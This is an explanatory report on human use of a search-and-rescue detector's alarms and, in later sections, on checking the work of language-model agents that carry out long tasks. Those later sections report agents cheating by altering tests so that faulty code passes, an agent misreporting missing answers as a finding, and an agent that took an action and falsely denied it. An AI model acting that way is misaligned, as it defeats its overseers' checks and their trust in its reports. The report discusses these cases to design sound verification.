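| Seconds | Two or three categories, marked on the target | A solid frame around a strong flag and a broken frame around a weak one |
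| A few minutes | A count, with the reason for any doubt | "Of 10 flags like this, about 7 are people. Strong glare" |
| Before a flight | A picture of the possible outcomes, with the minimum marked | 100 dots for the simulated flights, with those under 80 sectors in another colour |

The boundaries between categories should fall where the operator's action changes. If the crew gets ready for any flag with at least a 50% chance of being a person, flags at 62% and 66% can share a solid frame because the operator would treat them alike. Flags at 48% and 52% need different frames only if the check in bins shows a real difference between them. In the exercise with 400 flags, even a bin of 100 flags had an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way, so more than two or three categories would have implied more precision than the station had.

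The display also needs a way to show that it has no reliable figure. Nobody has tested the software in fog, but it will still calculate a score for every sector, and the usual conversion would turn each score into a believable percentage. The screen should show "no estimate: search by eye" instead, as the performance sheet does for the same conditions.

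## Setting alarms and tying each to an action

In the last example, the crew got ready for any flag with at least a 50% chance of being a person. The 50% was arbitrary, and a station can work out a better threshold from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When an action is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of acting when nobody is there, and L the loss from failing to act when somebody is. If the chance of a person is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and failing to act loses p × L. Acting is worthwhile when the expected loss is larger than the expected cost:

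p × L > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which to act:

action threshold = C ÷ (C + L)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The patient should therefore have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

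For the detector, suppose that L is 100, the harm from a needless closer look is 1, and the harm from a needless launch is 20. A closer look is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. A launch is worthwhile if that chance is above 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. In open water, about 8% of the detector's alarms are real on average, which is between the two thresholds. The operator should therefore zoom in on every alarm but not launch on the alarm alone.

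These values make a person left in the water only five times as bad as a wasted flight, and many coastguards would set L far higher. If L were above about 220, launching on every flag would be better than ignoring every flag. But the operator can also look first, so the station should compare launching, ignoring and looking first.

### Taking a second look

In the earlier example of 10,000 sectors, the detector raised 543 alarms, 45 of them real. If the second look had the same error rates as the detector and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 real alarms and 25 of the 498 false ones. About 62% of the confirmed alarms would be real, well above the 17% needed for a launch.

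The second look also rejects a tenth of the true alarms, or 4 or 5 people whom the detector had found. Just under 1% of the rejected flags mark a person, so a third look would barely be worth the effort.

The table gives the value of each option over the 543 alarms, counting L for each person the crew goes to and subtracting the cost of looks and needless launches:

| What the operator does | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 3,000 |
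|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launches on every flag | −5,500 | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| Looks first, launches if the look confirms the flag | 3,000 | 39,500 | 120,500 |

Looking first is the best choice until L reaches about 2,000, a hundred times the cost of a needless launch. (The sum ignores the two minutes a look takes. If that delay could cost a life, launching at once becomes worthwhile at a lower L.)

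The second look helps much less if it shares errors with the first. If the software examined the next frame, it would confirm almost everything it had just flagged, and the chance that a flag was a person would stay near 8%. An operator can also repeat the software's mistakes, such as taking a barrel for a head. If the second look confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only 14% of confirmed flags would be real, too few to justify a launch.

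One benefit of shared errors is that a second look of the same kind would probably reject fewer than a tenth of the people the detector finds, because they tend to be the easy ones to see. The station should measure the second look on the detector's alarms, both real and false. It can make the looks more independent by using a thermal camera or filming the sector from another side.

### Comparing alarm thresholds

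The action threshold determines what the operator should do about a flag, whereas the alarm threshold determines which sectors get a flag in the first place. To choose between alarm thresholds, the station can use a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced for medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis*:

net benefit = (real alarms ÷ cases) − (false alarms ÷ cases) × [action threshold ÷ (1 − action threshold)]

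The last term, C ÷ L, is 20 ÷ 100 for launches, so five needless launches cancel out the benefit of finding one person. It is 1 ÷ 100 for closer looks.

Suppose the detector also has a strict setting, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Over 10,000 sectors, the two settings compare like this:

| | Normal setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
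| Empty sectors flagged | 498 | 50 |
| Alarms that are real | 8% | 38% |
| Net benefit if the operator looks at every flag | 40 | 30 |
| Net benefit if the operator launches on every flag | −55 | 20 |

A net benefit of 40 is worth as much as finding 40 people with no false alarms. The normal setting is better for an operator who looks before deciding whether to launch, and the strict setting is better for one who has no time to look.

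A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of action thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on every case and on none. Here the normal setting is best for actions that become worthwhile at a probability between about 0.05% and 3%, and the strict setting is best from 3% to 38%. Above 38%, the operator would do better to ignore the flags. Two officers might disagree about whether a launch needs a 10% or a 25% chance that a person is there, but both should choose the strict setting.

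The method also helps when other measures conflict. A 2023 article with the same main title, *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One was better at separating patients with cancer from those without it, with an area under the curve of 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted risks were somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit accounts for how both the better separation and the miscalibration affect the decision to intervene.

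The table does not account for how the alarms affect the operator. It assumes that the operator responds to the five-hundredth flag as carefully as to the first.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether people's compliance with alarms is independent of their reliance on silence. If it were, false alarms would only make people slower to act on alarms, and misses would only make them less willing to depend on silence.

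Dixon and colleagues' experiment supported only the second half of this, because false alarms harmed both kinds of behaviour. Students whose aid was prone to misses acted on every true alarm. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms acted on 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. False alarms may have done wider harm because they interrupt people more often.

Other experiments suggest that misses can matter just as much. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes one in which Gérard and Manzey (2010) varied how often alarms and silences were correct. When the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%, people followed alarms without checking about 25% less often. A fall in the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had an equally large effect. In another experiment Schuler describes, student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every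 miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each.

Schuler also pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once. People followed alarms more often when alarms were correct more often, and relied on silence more when silence was correct more often. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that false alarms do more damage than misses.

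Whether people can check an alarm also affects how they respond to it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant control room. According to Schuler, people who couldn't check the alarms ignored many of them when few were correct, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. People who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But when the other task they were doing became more demanding, they went back to ignoring alarms.

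An operator whose alarms are right 8% of the time might stop looking at them. The zoom button makes that less likely, but the risk returns on a busy night. The station should log how many flags the operator opens, and how quickly, during the busiest hours.

### The 70% estimate

An aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid, according to a widely used estimate from Wickens and Dixon (2007). They collected 35 results from 20 studies and compared people using imperfect aids with people working alone. They then fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to the gain or loss in performance, and the line crossed zero at about 70%.

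An aid can make people perform worse only if they use it when they should ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that people may do this, continuing to depend on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%.

The estimate is rough, though. As Schuler points out, reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results, and the analysis did not consider whether people could check the alarms. The analysis also gives one figure for aids that err in different ways, but when Dixon and colleagues tested two equally reliable aids, only one made students worse at detecting failures.

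A bigger problem for the coastguard is that reliability here means overall accuracy, and failures are far more common in laboratory studies than in real work. In open water, even a broken detector that never flagged anything would pass the 70% test.

In Schuler's own analysis, people tended to switch from checking alarms to following them when about 70% of alarms were correct, and made the same switch for silences at about 60%. The data on checking came from only three studies of alarms and two of silences. These figures describe people's behavior, but the right point to switch depends on C and L. If a needless launch costs 20 and a missed person 100, an alarm with a 40% chance of being real justifies a launch when there is no time to check.

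### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, which has several levels, can separate flags that need an immediate response from those that just need a look. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms on people who tracked a target while monitoring a display of numbers. They found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their load. The experiment had about 8,000 trials but only six students. According to Schuler, graded alarms beat ordinary ones only when the tracking was difficult.

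Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared different numbers of levels. Their 44 students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students could not check the containers themselves, and had to decide within five seconds whether to repair each one. All three systems raised 68 alerts but divided them differently:

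| System | Alert | Alerts that were correct | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm or silence | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly.

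The scoring helps explain this. Students lost 2 points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so the action threshold was 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50%. Ignoring the yellow alerts was the right choice, and so was ignoring the plain alarm, since only 43% of its alerts were correct. The results might differ if a missed fault did far more harm than a needless repair, as it does at sea.

A simpler alarm might have worked just as well. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students with three levels may have acted on red and amber and treated yellow as no alert, which would make the system an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. An alarm covering only the red and amber containers would flag 34, 23 of them faulty. Someone who repaired all 34 would miss 7 faults, compared with about 10 for a student who acted on only two-thirds of the amber alerts. In the same kind of simulation, people given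 a single stricter alarm have acted on all its alerts and missed fewer faults than people given graded alarms.

The detector could raise a strong flag for anything that passes the strict setting and a weak flag for anything else above the normal threshold. Over 10,000 sectors, it would raise 80 strong flags, 30 of them for actual people, and 463 weak flags, 15 of them for actual people. About 3% of weak flags would be real, which is still enough to justify checking them.

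Operators may treat weak flags as the students treated yellow alerts, and leave 15 of the 50 people in the water. A stricter single alarm would have the same effect. Grading makes sense for the coastguard only if each level has its own action and the station checks that operators carry out the action for weak flags too.

The second action could be getting the crew ready while the operator zooms in. This saves two minutes, so L is now the loss from a two-minute delay, which is much smaller than the loss of a person. If L is 8 and the loss from getting ready needlessly is 2, the action threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. The crew should get ready for strong flags, at 38%, but not for weak ones.

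### How many alarms a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with too many alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. After lightning upset the process, operators faced an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours, and several failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

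The International Society of Automation (ISA) considers fewer than 6 alarms an hour very likely to be acceptable, 12 about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 very likely to be too demanding. It acknowledges that not everyone agrees with these numbers. According to *Chemical Engineering*, the targets in the main industry guides come largely from the experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them.

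The limits are low because responding to an alarm takes several steps. According to another Chemical Engineering article, the operator has to detect the alarm, investigate the cause, choose an action, carry it out, and then watch to make sure it worked.

A flag from the detector usually takes only two minutes to check, so the coastguard's limit may be higher than ISA's, but the operator must also watch video of the sectors the detector hasn't flagged. The performance sheet shows about 4 alarms an hour by day, which is within the acceptable range, and 10 on a calm night, which is close to ISA's maximum. Before lowering the alarm threshold at night, the station should try the new setting in an exercise and check whether operators still watch the video.

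An hourly average can hide a burst of alarms. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If a patch of whitecaps sets off 12 flags in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to check, the operator has 24 minutes of checking to do, and a swimmer flagged last may wait for most of that time.

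The station can reduce the number of alarms without raising the threshold. Under IChemE's definition, an alarm signals a problem that requires the operator to act, so anything that needs no action, such as a completed search leg, belongs in a log. The software can also combine repeated flags on the same drifting object into one.

When several flags arrive together, the operator needs to know which to open first. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the most common way to rank alarms, a grid that combines how serious the consequences are with how long the operator has to respond. For the coastguard, every missed person is equally serious, so the software should rank flags by how likely each is to show a person and how much time is left to respond.

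NIH also describes suppressing expected alarms when many go off at once. That is risky at sea, because the software might suppress a flag on a swimmer among the whitecaps. It would be safer to group the flags from that patch of water into one alarm that directs the operator to search it by eye.

### What to put in the message

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, wants operators to have a defined response to each alarm and enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A flashing frame gives neither the response nor the time. A message can supply both by covering six points, shown here for the detector's two kinds of flag at 14:10:

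| | Weak flag | Strong flag |
|---|---|---|
| What | Possible person in the water | Possible person in the water |
| Where | Sector 214, likely drift marked on the map | Sector 87, likely drift marked on the map |
| How sure | Of 100 flags like this, about 3 are people | Of 100 flags like this, about 38 are people |
| How long is left | A crew must leave by 14:35 | A crew must leave by 14:35 |
| What to do | Zoom in | Get the crew ready and zoom in |
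| How to undo it | Reopen a dismissed flag from the list | Stand the crew down by radio |

The deadline should be the last moment when the action can still work. Suppose a person could survive for 60 minutes after the drone took the picture. If the picture is 20 minutes old and the flight takes 15 minutes, the crew has to leave within 25 minutes. It is better to show the deadline as a clock time, because "25 minutes" will be wrong if the operator reads it late.

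Inaccurate commands did the most harm in the simulated icing flights, so the instruction shown with a flag should include only steps that have little downside if the flag is wrong, such as zooming in.

Making an action easy to undo also reduces C. If a crew can turn back early, C for a needless launch might be 5 instead of 20, and the action threshold for a launch would fall from 17% to about 5%. An ordinary 8% flag would then justify launching when the operator has no way to look first, as long as the crew could later learn, for example from a nearby ship's report, that they should turn back.

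Dismissing a flag is an action too, and someone can die if an operator does it by mistake. In the coastguard's exercises, operators mistook 2 of 45 real flags for debris. If the software keeps a list of dismissed flags with their pictures, a second person can review them while there is still time to send the helicopter.

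## Reporting the performance of AI agents that carry out long tasks

Four hours of work by a software agent is harder to review than a dismissed flag, which a second person can judge from its picture in a minute or two. The agent's finished product may look right even if something went wrong along the way.

Suppose the station's technical officer uses an agent built on a language model to rebuild the detector's performance sheet after each round of trials. The agent opens the recordings, matches flags to dummies, calculates the rates and writes the new sheet. This takes the officer four hours by hand. If the agent drops the blurred pictures, or counts every frame of one dummy as a separate trial, the new sheet will look normal, but its figures will mislead the operators.

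The officer decides whether to give the agent a job and, once it is done, how much of the result to check. Long jobs give an agent many chances to fail. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and no errors are corrected, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. Agents do correct some of their errors, so testers should measure success on whole jobs rather than calculate it from the individual steps. Defence testers have no binding procedure for this, since DoD Manual 5000.101 excluded generative AI when the Pentagon issued it.

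### Two agents with the same average

An agent can also succeed at a job on Monday and fail at the same job on Tuesday. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, eight runs will all succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). But an agent could also average 90% by always succeeding at nine jobs in ten and always failing at the tenth:

| | Fails at random | Always fails at one job in ten |
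|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that eight runs of one job all succeed | 43% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one of the eight succeeds | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| What the officer should do | Check every result, and try again after a failure | Find out which jobs fail and do those by hand |

Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. The evaluation group METR ran GPT-5, a 2025 model, several times on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a later model, Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but solved only four reliably.

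### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to report alongside average success, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | Double the share of a task's runs that succeed, subtract 1, square the result, and average over tasks | 9 runs in 10 succeed: 0.64 |
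| Consistency: mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between how often two runs use each type of action | Read, edit, test against read, test, edit: 1 |
| Consistency: order of actions | 1 minus the number of changes that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the longer list's length | The same two runs: 0.33 |
| Consistency: resources | Divide the standard deviation of cost, time and so on by the mean, average these ratios, and raise *e* to minus the result | The standard deviation is half the mean: 0.61 |
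| Robustness: faults | Success when tools fail ÷ normal success, capped at 1 | 80% falls to 76%: 0.95 |
| Robustness: environment | The same, when data formats or tool interfaces change | 80% stays at 80%: 1 |
| Robustness: wording | The same, when testers rephrase the instruction | 80% falls to 60%: 0.75 |
| Predictability: calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error | States 90%, succeeds 75% of the time: 0.85 |
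| Predictability: discrimination | Pair every success with every failure, and take the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 3 pairs in 4: 0.75 |
| Predictability: Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | States 90% and fails: 0.19 |
| Safety: compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 96 in 100: 0.96 |
| Safety: harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | All low: 0.75 |

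The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested each model with rephrased instructions, deliberate faults and altered data formats.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models. The improvement was moderate in customer service and barely detectable on the general tasks. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely.

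Most models still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but some did noticeably worse when testers reworded the request. The technical officer should save the exact instruction that worked in testing and test any new wording before relying on it.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two safety measures by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that exposes private data (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a minor slip (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters. For the same reason, the officer should ask for both safety measures and a list of the worst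 violations.

These results come from two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a language model judged the violations. Five runs per task is also few. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with five runs it would average 0.2. Stronger models have come out since, but according to Rabanser and colleagues, better average performance guarantees reliability only when an agent never fails. Two agents that sometimes fail can have the same average and still need quite different supervision.

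Errors in a test can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident. The researchers used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found mistakes in the other 24. The models' calibration looked better on the remaining 26.

### How long a task to hand over

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times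 faster than people do.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon measured six months ago is about a third of the current one.

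Someone who hands over real work usually needs more than even odds. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. METR's curve has this form, where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

GPT-5's two horizons give a k of about 0.8, from which the rest of its curve follows. The last column assumes that the same k holds for a model with a 27-hour horizon:

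| Success rate needed | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. If that is right, splitting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may not make each piece much safer to delegate than the whole job.

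Even the 50% figures are approximate, with a usual error of about a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time barely changed.

The type of work matters more than any of this. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. Its main tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they are more like a job for a new contractor than one that depends on knowing the station. In the November update, models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time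 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside AI companies are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. Because results vary this much between types of job, the officer should ask for a success rate for each type.

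Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally, which is roughly 12 minutes by Naam's ratios. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. Both could be true, since an agent may sometimes complete a task that would take a person days and still fail one in five short tasks.

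### Benchmark scores and usable work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this gap.

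These percentages are the share of Epoch's criteria that the work met, not the share of jobs that were usable. In an October round with earlier versions, the two leading models each averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The test therefore leaves out some of the work that agents already do well.

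In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have missed the error.

### When checking costs less than doing the job

Suppose that checking catches every error and the officer redoes failed jobs by hand. The officer then checks every result, and also does some of the jobs:

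time with the agent = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

This is less than the time by hand only when:

checking time < success rate × time by hand

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves time on the four-hour performance sheet only if checking its work, including writing the instruction, takes less than 168 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the average total is 132 minutes instead of 240, made up of 60 minutes of checking and an average of 72 minutes redoing failed work by hand. At the success rates reported from OpenAI, and if each job takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's work would have to take less than 142 minutes for training-run checks and less than 45 minutes for the complex coding.

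No draft met the standard on Epoch's tasks, so the success rate is zero and, under the rule, delegation never saves time. It could still save time if repairing a draft is quicker than starting again. For example, an hour of checking and 90 minutes of repairs would take less time than doing a four-hour task by hand.

After a failure, the operator can also run the agent again, but whether this saves time depends on whether the agent keeps failing at the same jobs. If the 30% of failures are random, retrying once before doing the job by hand cuts the average time from 132 minutes to about 100, but if the agent always fails at the same jobs, the retry raises the average to 150.

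### When checks miss errors

Real checks miss things. Suppose the officer's check catches 80% of failed sheets. Of 100 sheets, 70 are right, 24 go back for redoing by hand, and 6 wrong ones go up on the wall. The share of accepted work that is wrong is:

(failure rate × share of failures missed) ÷ (success rate + failure rate × share of failures missed)

That is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%. Meanwhile the average time falls from 132 minutes to 118 because the officer redoes fewer sheets, so a station that measured only time saved would mistake careless checking for an improvement.

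Delegation saves 122 minutes per sheet before counting the harm from missed errors, which remain in 6 sheets out of 100. It stops being worthwhile if the average missed error does as much harm as losing 122 ÷ 0.06 minutes, or about 34 hours, of work. (This assumes that the officer makes no errors by hand, which overstates the officer's accuracy.) A wrong sheet that leads an operator to stop watching the video at night could easily do more harm than that. The station can estimate the share of errors the officer catches, taken here as 80%, by planting known errors in finished sheets and counting how many the officer finds.

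Cheating makes checks less effective, because a cheating agent makes a job look finished when it isn't, for example by altering a test so faulty code passes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in December by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

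The rates will differ in the officer's own work, since they depend on the jobs, but differences this large should affect how much the officer checks. At 0.8%, one run in 125 would involve cheating, so occasional deep checks might be enough for work where an error does little harm. If the rate is 50.9%, passing a test that the agent could have altered is almost no evidence that the work is sound. The rates also make it harder to choose between the two leading models. Fable did better work in Epoch's test, but Astra cheated less, which matters because a reviewer is more likely to notice a mediocre draft than a disguised failure.

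### Stated confidence

An officer with too many results to check can use an agent's confidence ratings to choose which ones to check, but only if the ratings tend to be lower when the agent has failed. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. Confidence that matched the agent's actual success rate had become noticeably more common in recent models, particularly Claude models. The ratings had generally become better at separating successes from failures in customer service, but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

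Discrimination matters more for deciding what to check. Suppose 70 of 100 sheets are right. The agent gives 50 sheets a confidence of 96%, and 48 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 44%, and 22 of them are right. The officer could then skip the first 50 and save 50 hours, but would miss two wrong sheets. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on how much harm a wrong sheet does.

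Experiments on shorter decisions suggest that readers rely too heavily on an AI's statements of confidence. Students in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft accepted more wrong advice when it was labelled "highly confident", even though the label was accurate on average. Long tasks may make this worse, because checking the work takes an hour instead of seconds. Showing the agent's record next to its claim would be safer: "Of the last 40 sheets it marked above 90%, 33 passed a full check."

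### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents usually end a job with a summary of what they did, and it can be wrong about the very thing the officer needs to know. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had taken an action and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough to base reports on logs and tested results:

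| What the agent's summary states | What the officer should look at |
|---|---|
| It used all 400 dummies | The log of files opened, compared with the trial record |
| Sensitivity by day is 97% | The officer's own recount of 20 dummies chosen at random |
| The calculations passed their tests | The result of tests that the agent could not edit |
| It changed nothing else | The storage system's list of changed files |

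A review by another copy of the same model is a weak substitute for these checks. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work.

The officer can then write a performance sheet for the agent, based on 20 fully checked runs of each job:

| Job | Usable results | Time by hand | Time to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort trial video by sea state | 20 of 20 | 2 hours | 10 minutes | Delegate and check a sample |
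| Rebuild the detector's sheet | 14 of 20 | 4 hours | 1 hour | Delegate, recount 20 dummies and read the log |
| Recommend a new alarm threshold | 3 of 20 | 3 hours | 2 hours | Do it by hand |

Twenty runs are enough for these decisions, though not for a precise success rate. As with the 20 people in the detector's night test, 14 successes in 20 runs could mean a true rate as low as 46%. Even at that rate, checking would be worthwhile if it took up to 110 minutes, so an hour of checking is fine. But 20 successes in 20 runs could still mean a true failure rate of about 14%, so the officer keeps checking a sample of the sorted video.

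Like the detector's sheet, this sheet needs a version number and an expiry date. It should also give the exact instruction and the tools the agent could use, because changing either can alter the results. The expiry date should be early, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling every few months. A job that the officer rightly does by hand in December may be worth testing with the agent again by spring.

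## Testing the operator and the system together

The officer's 20 runs show how often the agent's work is usable when somebody checks all of it. On an ordinary day the officer may be tired and check less, so the station also needs to know how good the work is after the officer has finished with it. The station has measured the detector's error rates with dummies, but several estimates also depend on what operators do. One is the guess that a watchful operator finds 40% of the people the detector misses. The station has to test operators and the detector together to replace such guesses with measurements.

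### Setting up the test

The test should compare operators alone, the detector alone, and both together on the same kind of search. Comparing the combined result with each of the others shows the station whether the detector helps operators and whether operators add anything to the detector. Scoring the detector alone requires a rule that turns flags into actions, such as launching on every strong flag.

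How well a person and an AI perform together is hard to predict from how each performs alone. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) describes a simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone filmed the road ahead. Either a person or an AI judged whether each road was clear. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. The researchers tried several ways of sharing the work, and the combined results did not simply fall between those for the person alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map without changing the density of mines changed how some arrangements compared. The people in this study were also simulated, so its results are a reason to test the system with real people but do not predict what that test would find.

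The coastguard can use recordings of its dummy trials. Each operator searches some recordings with the detector and others without it, and never sees the same one twice. Half the operators should start with the detector and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both arrangements equally.

The participants should be the people who will do the job, including new staff. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, however, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. A 2020 US defence instruction quoted by DoD (2023) calls for actual operators to carry out whole missions in a controlled setting. For the coastguard, that means searching, answering the radio, briefing the crew and perhaps handling a second distress call, because an operator who has nothing to do but check flags will check them all.

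Failures are the hardest thing to supply. In open water the detector misses a person about once in every 2,000 sectors, so an operator would wait an average of 20 hours for one miss, and testers have to add more. The soldiers in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, for example, fired live rounds with an aid that was only 60% reliable in some trials. The coastguard should use recordings in which the detector actually missed a dummy. If testers deleted correct flags at random, many of the "missed" dummies would be easy to see, and operators would look better at catching misses than they are.

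Adding failures has a drawback, because an operator who encounters a miss every ten minutes will watch the video more closely than one who encounters a miss every 20 hours. Some sessions should therefore run for three quiet hours before the first miss, and the station should report those sessions separately.

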